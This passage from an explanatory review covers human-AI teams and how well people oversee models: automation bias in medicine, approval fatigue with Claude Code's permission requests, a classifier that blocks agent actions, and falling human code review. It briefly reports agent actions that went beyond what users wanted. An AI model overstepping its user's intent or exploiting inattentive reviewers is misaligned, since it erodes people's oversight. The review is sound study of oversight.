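Horvitz adds two ways to limit the harm from poor guesses. The agent can do less when it is uncertain. For example, when LookOut can't identify the day of a meeting, it shows the most relevant week instead. The agent can also wait for a better moment to offer help. Timing data from several users showed that people spent longer on long emails before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waits longer when the email is longer. These data support the timing model, but Horvitz does not report a test of whether LookOut saved people time.

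In a group, an agent may not know what the person is trying to do. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) describe a driving assistant that detects heavy traffic on a route past a pharmacy. A warning helps only if the driver still plans to stop there. With Kamar, they developed a method in which an agent reasons about only the part of a person's plan that affects its own work, so it can compute decisions about interruptions faster.

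When many agents share one operator, their questions compete for the operator's time. Twenty drones could each calculate that a question justifies a penalty of 2, but if each question takes two minutes, the operator needs 40 minutes to answer them all. Later questions should carry a higher penalty because each one delays a rescue or another drone's answer. A collective therefore needs to rank its questions together, which the rule for one agent and one user doesn't do.

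### Forming teams among strangers

The number of ways to divide a group into teams grows very quickly with the size of the group. Ten members can divide into separate teams in 115,975 ways, before anyone assigns tasks. Jennings and colleagues write that existing methods for coordinating teams had handled tens of members, while a disaster response might have hundreds or thousands.

One suggested approach to planning uses the fact that most members don't affect one another directly. A medical team in the north of a city may compete for an ambulance with two nearby teams but have no need to coordinate with a drone in the south. Agents can therefore agree on a good plan by exchanging messages with the members they affect, without any one program having to compare every possible plan. They may miss the best plan, but finding it could take too long to be useful.

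Most earlier methods also assumed that everyone's goals and limits were known and that members had similar computing power. But a phone with a weak signal can't take part in planning the way a server can. Jennings and colleagues say that existing methods for planning under uncertainty did not scale to large, urgent problems.

Agents that have worked with the same people before can predict who will do a task well. Gal and Grosz report benefits from such predictions in citizen science, where volunteers help with research tasks such as classifying objects in the sky. In a new disaster, most volunteers have no record to learn from, so the collective has to rely on what they say about themselves or give them small tasks first, which takes time.

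Teams that last longer can learn which information each member needs. Gal and Grosz describe a method by Amir and colleagues that tracks how strongly each member's work affects the others', then sends each member the most relevant information. In a laboratory study, this method led to higher productivity and a lower perceived workload than standard approaches. It was designed for long-term groups such as healthcare teams, so it may help less in short-lived ones.

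Frequent changes to teams can harm teamwork even when they match people to tasks better. Jennings and colleagues point out that people prefer stability and trust, and may object to taking instructions from software. An agent that moves a firefighter to a slightly better-matched team ignores what the firefighter has learned about working with the old team. A planner could penalize each change, much as a deferral rule can penalize using a person's time.

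Changes to the agents can also disrupt a team. Gal and Grosz explain that updating a model may raise its accuracy overall but lower it for some users, who then trust the model less. They cite a method by Martinez and colleagues that personalises updates and made models more accurate and more compatible with what users expected.

### Paying people to join and to recruit others

In 2009 DARPA, an American defence research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the team that located them. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, 2011) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes. The team had recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

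The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The person who found it would get $2,000, and each person further up the chain of invitations would get half as much as the person they had invited. Suppose Ana invites Ben, Ben invites Carla, Carla invites Dev, and Dev finds a balloon:

| Person | Payment |
|---|---|
| Dev, who finds the balloon | $2,000 |
| Carla, who invited Dev | $1,000 |
| Ben, who invited Carla | $500 |
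| Ana, who invited Ben | $250 |
| Total | $3,750 |

With n people in the chain, the total is $4,000 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches but never reaches $4,000. According to MIT News, the remainder went to charity.

Carla earns $1,000 if Dev finds a balloon that she would probably never have seen, whereas in an ordinary contest, telling him about it would have created a rival. The payment gives people a reason to recruit friends in distant places, and the team's members did recruit at longer distances than a model of ordinary online friendships predicted. On average, each member brought in 0.8 others, compared with 0.26 in an earlier study of newsletter recommendations. The largest chain of recruitment, including its branches, contained 602 people.

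The scheme can also reward cheating. If Dev signed up again under a false name as his own recruit, he would collect $3,000 instead of $2,000, and Carla's share would fall to $500. A large reward for finding a balloon can also encourage people to invent sightings, so any collective that pays for reports has to budget for checking them.

The contest can't show how much of MIT's success came from the payments. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology promised to give all its winnings to the American Red Cross and found nine balloons with 1,400 active members, though it had started earlier and had mass media coverage. Another competitor, George Hotz, found four through his large Twitter following and got four more by trading with other teams. Pickard thinks altruism alone was not enough to mobilise people on a large scale, but nine balloons out of ten is a good result for an appeal to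 charity.

Jennings and colleagues contrast the balloon contest with the 2012 MyHeartMap Challenge, in which people searched Philadelphia for defibrillators. They say the challenge attracted very few volunteers, even though it used essentially the same incentive scheme. Their explanation is that it appealed mainly to people's wish to save heart attack patients, while MIT's scheme gave people a financial reason to find balloons and recruit friends.

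The size of the rewards may matter as much as people's motives. MyHeartMap offered $50 for the first report of each of 200 selected defibrillators and $10,000 to whoever reported the most. Under MIT's rule, a $50 prize would give the finder $25, the person who invited them $12.50 and that person's inviter $6.25. The search also lasted eight weeks instead of one exciting day, and searchers had to persuade staff to let them see and photograph the devices. Still, 313 individuals and teams registered, and they submitted 1,429 entries covering 852 different devices. A contest can thus produce a useful map even if it fails to spread by invitation.

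Money is only one possible reward. Jennings and colleagues mention a website where lawyers give free advice because good answers raise their public ranking and may bring in clients. Volunteers on Zooniverse, a citizen science platform, often pick the tasks they like best, which may not be the ones a project needs most. In the disaster scenario, organisers would therefore give extra credit for urgent tasks outside a volunteer's own area.

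### Keeping a record of who did what

Provenance is the record of what information a claim came from, who was responsible for it, and how they produced it. For example, a coordinator might read that a school is empty and send the rescue team elsewhere. An agent may have produced that claim by combining a drone's photograph, an online volunteer's label and an old text message. If the photograph turns out to show a different school, the coordinator can use the provenance record to find every decision that relied on the photograph.

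Such a record helps people judge which information to trust, as well as who is to blame when something goes wrong. Within two weeks of the Fukushima nuclear accident, local people had built and deployed more than 500 radiation sensors. Their readings could fill gaps in official data, but someone using them would want to know which sensor produced each reading and whether nearby sensors gave similar ones. Jennings and colleagues suggest that agents could use patterns in past records to learn which sources to trust.

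Provenance systems have mostly recorded what computers do, which is easier to log than what people do. A volunteer may forget to report a visit, or a message may arrive after the decision it should have informed. Jennings and colleagues propose attaching probabilities to uncertain parts of the record. They also propose merging common sequences of steps, since a full record may be too long to understand.

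More detailed records also reveal more about the people in them. A log of where volunteers went and how quickly they worked could help a planner notice fatigue, but an employer might later use it to judge them. Jennings and colleagues criticise the usual practice of asking people to accept complex terms once, and want them to have continuing control over their data. They leave open who should be responsible when a joint decision goes wrong. A log may show that a coordinator approved a plan without showing whether the coordinator had time to read it.

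### What researchers have built and measured

Several of the same researchers built and tested such systems in ORCHID, a British research project. *Human-agent collaboration for disaster response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports field trials using AtomicOrchid, an outdoor game in which players carry out rescues while a simulated radioactive cloud spreads. Rescues need players with particular roles, so the team has to keep matching people to tasks. In some trials a planning agent suggested the matches, and in others people arranged everything themselves.

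Teams that could request plans from the agent completed more tasks, and did so more efficiently. The human commanders adapted by taking a more supervisory role. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that the freedom to request plans could lead to poor performance if left unchecked. The results are fairly direct evidence for flexible autonomy, though a game can't reproduce the fear, exhaustion and damaged communications of a real disaster.

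A larger ORCHID system, HAC-ER, combined crowd reports, drone control, provenance tracking and planning for ground teams. The project tested the parts against conventional alternatives and held workshops and trials with experts and volunteers. It is harder to show that the parts keep working together when hundreds of people join than to show that each part works. Domfeh and Dancy, in their review of research on AI in disasters, still list scale and the difficulty of connecting different systems among the critical limitations.

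Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers classify galaxies from telescope images, provides evidence on a much larger scale about a simpler kind of cooperation. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the volunteers' stored answers in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*. One program estimated each volunteer's reliability, using the same basic idea as models of annotator error, and stopped collecting answers for a galaxy once the evidence was strong enough. A classifier then learned from the galaxies completed this way and took over others it could classify with confidence.

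| Method | Galaxies classified | Days of project time | Agreement with the project's original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, weighted by reliability | 226,124 | 92 | 95.7% |
| Volunteers and classifier | 210,803 | 32 | 93.1% |

Adding the classifier increased the daily classification rate to about 2.7 times its previous level, while disagreement with the original labels rose from 4.3% to 6.9%. The extra speed could justify the added disagreement in a survey of millions of galaxies, but might not in a search for rare types. The original labels also came from volunteers, so the percentages measure how often each method disagreed with the project's earlier conclusions. Because the study reused answers volunteers had already given, it couldn't show whether they would lose interest if the classifier took the easy galaxies and left them the hard ones.

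### Pooling answers and working together

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of collective in *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written medical cases, for which physicians had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five large language models diagnosed the same cases, and a program combined the lists. Collectives of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups made up of only physicians or only models.

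The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. When the models missed a diagnosis, physicians often had it on their lists. This is especially useful for open-ended questions, where wrong answers can scatter. If two of five members name the right disease and the other three each name a different wrong one, the right answer wins the vote even though most members are wrong.

If the three mistaken members had discussed the case and agreed on one wrong disease, that disease would have won by three votes to two. Pooling works best when members answer separately. In the study, the physicians did not see the models' answers, so they couldn't over-rely on them. The result doesn't show how physicians and models would perform if they discussed a case.

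Members who work together can combine information before they judge, which they can't do if their separate judgments are simply pooled. Suppose a drone detects someone on the top floor of a building, a firefighter knows that the stairs have collapsed, and a driver knows where the only ladder truck is. If each voted separately on where to send the truck, they might choose another building, but sharing this information first would make it obvious that the truck should go to this one.

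People and agents who work together also have to coordinate their actions. Two good rescue plans may both require the same truck at noon, and a program can't resolve that conflict by averaging the plans. The diagnosis study had no shared resources, changing roles or interruptions, so it supports pooling separate judgements but provides little evidence about flexible autonomy or agile teaming. It also used written cases, in which someone had already chosen the relevant facts, whereas a physician with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

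### Teams with language-model agents

Language models now let people instruct agents and discuss plans in ordinary language, which removes one practical obstacle to the collectives that Jennings and colleagues imagined. Domfeh and Dancy describe DisasterResponseGPT, which combines a language model with disaster response guidelines to produce several plans within seconds. People still have to judge whether a plan suits the roads, supplies and helpers available that day.

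Much of the research still gives people and agents fixed roles. Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI as Collaborative Partner* that people usually supervise agents that follow orders, on tasks that need little coordination. They take turns speaking in complete, unambiguous sentences, whereas members of real teams interrupt one another and change roles as events develop. Gervasio and colleagues propose an agent framework, COLLEAGUE, to support this more flexible teamwork.

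*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent guidance. Its 24 guidelines cover a team's work from formation to completion, as well as learning and managing emotions along the way. Some apply to the agent, which should explain its abilities and limits to its teammates. Others apply to the people working with it, to whoever designs the team, or to the organisation, which should train its staff and audit its teams periodically.

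Several guidelines address the same problems as the 2014 article. For flexible autonomy, people and agents should share the initiative on interdependent tasks, and the team should correct agents that stray from its goals. For agile teaming, agents should be modular so that designers can rearrange the team. Experts whom Yurrita and colleagues consulted also wanted firm limits on autonomy, such as preventing an agent from making payments or modifying files. Under Horvitz's rule, such a limit makes sense when one unwanted action could do so much damage that no realistic level of confidence would justify letting the agent act alone.

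Yurrita and colleagues developed the guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers. They drew 481 design recommendations from the papers, some stated directly and others inferred from the results. Because few studies had tested teams with language-model agents, the review covered collaboration with language models more broadly. A finding about a chatbot that answers questions may not apply to an agent that books travel or edits code.

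Ten more experts then assessed a draft of the guidelines, though the researchers discarded one expert's answers because their quality dropped, probably from fatigue. Each expert read about a failure involving a health, coding, legal or travel assistant and tried to use the guidelines to think of ways to prevent it. They mostly found the guidelines clear, and more relevant to coding and legal work than to travel. For the travel assistant, one asked, "Who is the team here?" This was an early test of whether the guidelines give experts useful ideas, and it did not compare teams that followed them with teams that didn't. All 25 experts across the two stages worked at academic institutions.

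Some of the experts worried that step-by-step explanations and lists of sources could make people over-rely on an agent, so Yurrita and colleagues replaced "explanations" with "information" in the guideline on checking output. It's unclear whether the new wording would reduce over-reliance, since people can also accept information without checking it.

Yurrita and colleagues say that current systems built on language models still depend on predefined workflows and static roles, much like the fixed authority that Jennings and colleagues criticised twelve years earlier. They suggest borrowing from older research on teams of agents, including methods for forming teams, assigning roles and enforcing rules. Poor record-keeping may be harder to fix with better software. One expert thought a database of past failures would be "really useful" but expected people to document the failures badly.

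## Do people notice when a model is wrong?

Human oversight works only if someone notices the errors. A reviewer can miss an error because their attention has faded, errors are so rare that they no longer expect one, or the model's answer has changed what they look for. Researchers studied these causes separately, mostly before language models existed, but a reviewer may face all of them at once.

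### Fading attention, rare errors and misleading advice

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the operators of automated industrial plants. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. She also pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

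Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if the reviewers aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They gave up each search sooner when they seldom found anything.

Test results are hard to apply to everyday work when cancer is much more common in the test than in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists respond to high cancer rates and AI support, using equal numbers of women with and without cancer. In the English screening data that Dvijotham and colleagues used to test deferral, about 1.6% of the women had cancer. Radiologists may find a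 larger share of the cancers in a test where half the women have cancer than they do in everyday screening.

Automation bias can occur even in a short session where the model is often wrong. Suppose a fact-checking model labels a sentence accurate and cites a web page. A reviewer may read that page for signs that the model is right and never search for pages that contradict it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research, much of it from aviation. It describes errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Both beginners and experts made these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them.

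### Why most of a reviewer's flags can be mistaken

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. That reviewer catches 12 errors and misses 8, but also flags 49 of the 980 good outputs. Of the 61 flags, 49 are mistaken, or four in five. The proportion gets worse as the model improves:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are mistaken |
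|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 43% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 99% |

If each flag leads to a second, more careful check, false alarms only take up time. They do more damage if the reviewer reverses every yes-or-no verdict they flag. With 20 errors per 1,000 verdicts, the reviewer would correct 12 wrong verdicts but make 49 correct ones wrong, raising the number of errors from 20 to 57. At these rates, reversing flagged verdicts adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 7.7% of all verdicts are wrong.

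The table also assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors as they become rarer, which the prevalence effect makes unlikely. If the catch rate falls to 30% when there are 5 errors per 1,000 outputs, the reviewer finds 1.5 of them on average instead of 3. A reviewer who expects few errors will probably flag fewer good outputs too. But even if they flag only 1% of good outputs, 87% of their flags will be mistaken.

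### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can separate automation bias from the prevalence effect by making wrong advice common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

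*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Each reader looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to harmless features.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | Brain scans rated clear with a false AI finding |
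|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Rarity can't explain why radiologists accepted so many wrong mammogram suggestions, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. However, these figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The brain scan study does include that baseline, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a larger simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

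A language model can also supply a fluent argument for its wrong answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of physicians given such advice. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

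*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unchanged LLM advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

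These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. That is a large effect, given that the advice was optional and only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

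In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Everyone received the flawed advice because the trial was testing whether cues about the advice's reliability would help. The cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

Planted errors may be more or less convincing than a model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied the latter in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites sources for its answers. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology first answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians'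 accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A supportive source was usually good evidence, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found one and on 65.8% of the others. The physicians had been told to examine the sources, so inattention alone doesn't seem to explain why they gave up correct answers. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible to begin with, which would make them easier to support and harder to reject.

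### Does expertise protect people?

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in both radiology studies. But wrong suggestions still affected even the most experienced radiologists reading mammograms, who rated fewer than half correctly after receiving one.

A larger study found that expertise gave stronger protection against wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' performance held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to defer to that advice. Xu suggests that experts can test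 an explanation against what they already know, while other people may treat it as part of the evidence.

Physicians, too, deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This may help explain why experienced radiologists did badly in the mammogram study, though the two tasks differ in many ways.

Knowing about AI may protect people from a model's errors less than knowing the subject does. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate a model's output, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, though, so their scores might have dropped further without the training.

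The people who gain most from a model's advice may also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains. An organisation that gives a model to junior staff because they need the help can't count on them to catch its errors.

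### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that asks permission before each action gives its user many small decisions, nearly all with the same answer. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and approving so many led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

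Many users had also reduced the number of permission requests they saw. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all requests. To find out what users miss, the company had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

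Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fading attention could explain this decline but not most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. Testers probably also missed dangerous commands because they were rare, with only one planted in each session.

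The study has weaknesses as evidence about ordinary users. Anthropic ran it to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than most users would. The comparison also doesn't include false alarms, in which a reviewer blocks a safe command. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

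### When the work arrives faster than people can review it

Programmers have long submitted changes to shared code as pull requests, which another programmer usually reads and approves before they become part of the product. AI tools let each programmer write more pull requests without giving reviewers more time to read them.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so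 the load on each reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 later. The number that people reviewed therefore rose from roughly 89 to 211, but the number that nobody reviewed also rose, from about 11 to 99.

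The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the company had reached a limit on detailed reviewing, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments.

These figures measure how much reviewing people did, not how many errors they missed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did fixes soon after merging. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or perhaps the damage had not yet appeared, because badly designed code can work for years before anyone needs to change it. He and colleagues think the evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality but not slower or hidden harm.

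Human review declined partly because the company chose to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, not only because people were overwhelmed. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. Its main estimate, based on changes in each developer's own output over time, is an increase of about 46%, smaller than the doubling in the raw figures. The company had no spending limits on AI tools and many new codebases, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere.

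The evidence from public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. For the group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

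*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code probably know it less well, yet their pull requests were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Is it sometimes reasonable not to check?

A person who skips a check may have judged that it isn't worth the effort. In the example with 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, the reviewer has to read about 83 outputs for every error they catch. If each takes a minute, checking is worthwhile only if catching an error saves more than 83 minutes of work or prevents an equivalent amount of harm. With one error per 1,000, the figure rises to about 28 hours. These totals exclude the time spent on false alarms.

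Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* turns this reasoning into a model of a recruiter who receives AI advice. A correct decision is worth 1, and the recruiter can guarantee one by making an effort, which subtracts C from that value. After seeing the advice, the recruiter makes the effort only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI's signal means a candidate has an 80% chance of being good, hiring without checking has a 20% chance of error, so the recruiter checks and decides correctly. If the signal means a 95% chance, the risk of error is only 5%, so the recruiter hires without checking. A recruiter who always received 95% signals would make more errors than one who always received 80% signals, but would have a higher average payoff (0.95 compared with 0.90). A better AI can therefore lead to more hiring errors without anyone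 being careless.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications on the applicant's mathematical ability. The right answers came from an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. They judged 4 applications alone and 8 with the AI, learning the right answer after each. They got no feedback on the remaining 32, which counted towards the main results. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

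Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and copied its advice less than those with the 85% AI, as the model predicts. They were also more accurate on a measure that took their confidence into account. The difference came from more experienced recruiters, who benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

The difference in accuracy is less convincing than the difference in effort. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate. These groups also read slightly different descriptions of their AI, such as "very well" instead of "well", which may have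 affected them.

Collins's figures also suggest that the recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled at least one recommendation in ten, which lost them bonus money. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't cover this mistake, because in it effort always produces the right answer.

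Better evidence for the rational account comes from experiments that directly vary how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and how much money a right answer would earn. In medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a finding that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify.

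Claude Code's users also seem to check some things more than others. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan can shape hours of work, so it may deserve more attention, but plans may also contain more to disagree with. Even the testers' declining performance could be partly reasonable, because after 50 harmless requests a careful person would think the next one less likely to be dangerous.

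Skipping a check can be reasonable for a reviewer, who saves time, but bad for the patient or customer who may be harmed by an error. To judge when a check is worth doing, the reviewer also needs a realistic idea of how often the model is wrong and how much harm an error would do. That is hard to learn when errors are rare and nobody tells the reviewer about them.

The rational account also explains only the errors people miss because they didn't check. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had already worked out their own answers and judged CORA's sources, so they had done much of the checking before they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

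## When does a person with a model do better than the model alone?

A reviewer who catches many of a model's errors can still make its output worse. Suppose a model is right on 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors adds 4 right answers. If the reviewer also changes 5% of the model's right answers to wrong ones, that removes 4.5, and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

### The break-even ratio

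Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer changes the accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × s.

This is above zero only when

c / s > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the model gives for each wrong one, which is 9 for a model with 90% accuracy. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 40% to 5%, or 8, which is slightly too low.

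| Model's accuracy | Break-even ratio | Share of right answers a reviewer can spoil before doing harm, if they correct 40% of errors | Most a perfect reviewer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 26.7% | 40 points |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% | 25 points |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% | 10 points |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% | 1 point |

A reviewer who helps one model can therefore lower the accuracy of a better one. The reviewer in the example would add 1.75 percentage points to the accuracy of an 85% accurate model but subtract 2.75 points from that of a 95% accurate model. With a ratio of 8, the reviewer lowers accuracy when the model's own accuracy is above 8/9, or 88.9%.

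When a question has only two possible answers, a reviewer who notices an error can correct it by choosing the other answer. With more answers, the reviewer also has to find the right one. For example, a doctor may notice that a diagnosis is wrong but replace it with another wrong diagnosis.

The same formula shows that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can improve on it only by keeping most of its answers and overruling it where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the reviewer instead ignores the model and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the model's. If the reviewer's accuracy is h, they correct a share h of the model's errors and spoil a share 1 − h of its right answers. The ratio of these shares is h/(1 − h), which passes the break-even point only if h is higher than the model's accuracy, a.

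### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported enough data on people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. These 74 papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

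The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the team converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people with a model average 78%, the model alone gets 80%, and the standard deviation is 8 points, then g is about −2/8, or −0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores varied half as much, the same two-point loss would give −0.5, so readers can't tell from g alone how many extra errors people made.

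On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Compared with the better party | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 (not significant) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
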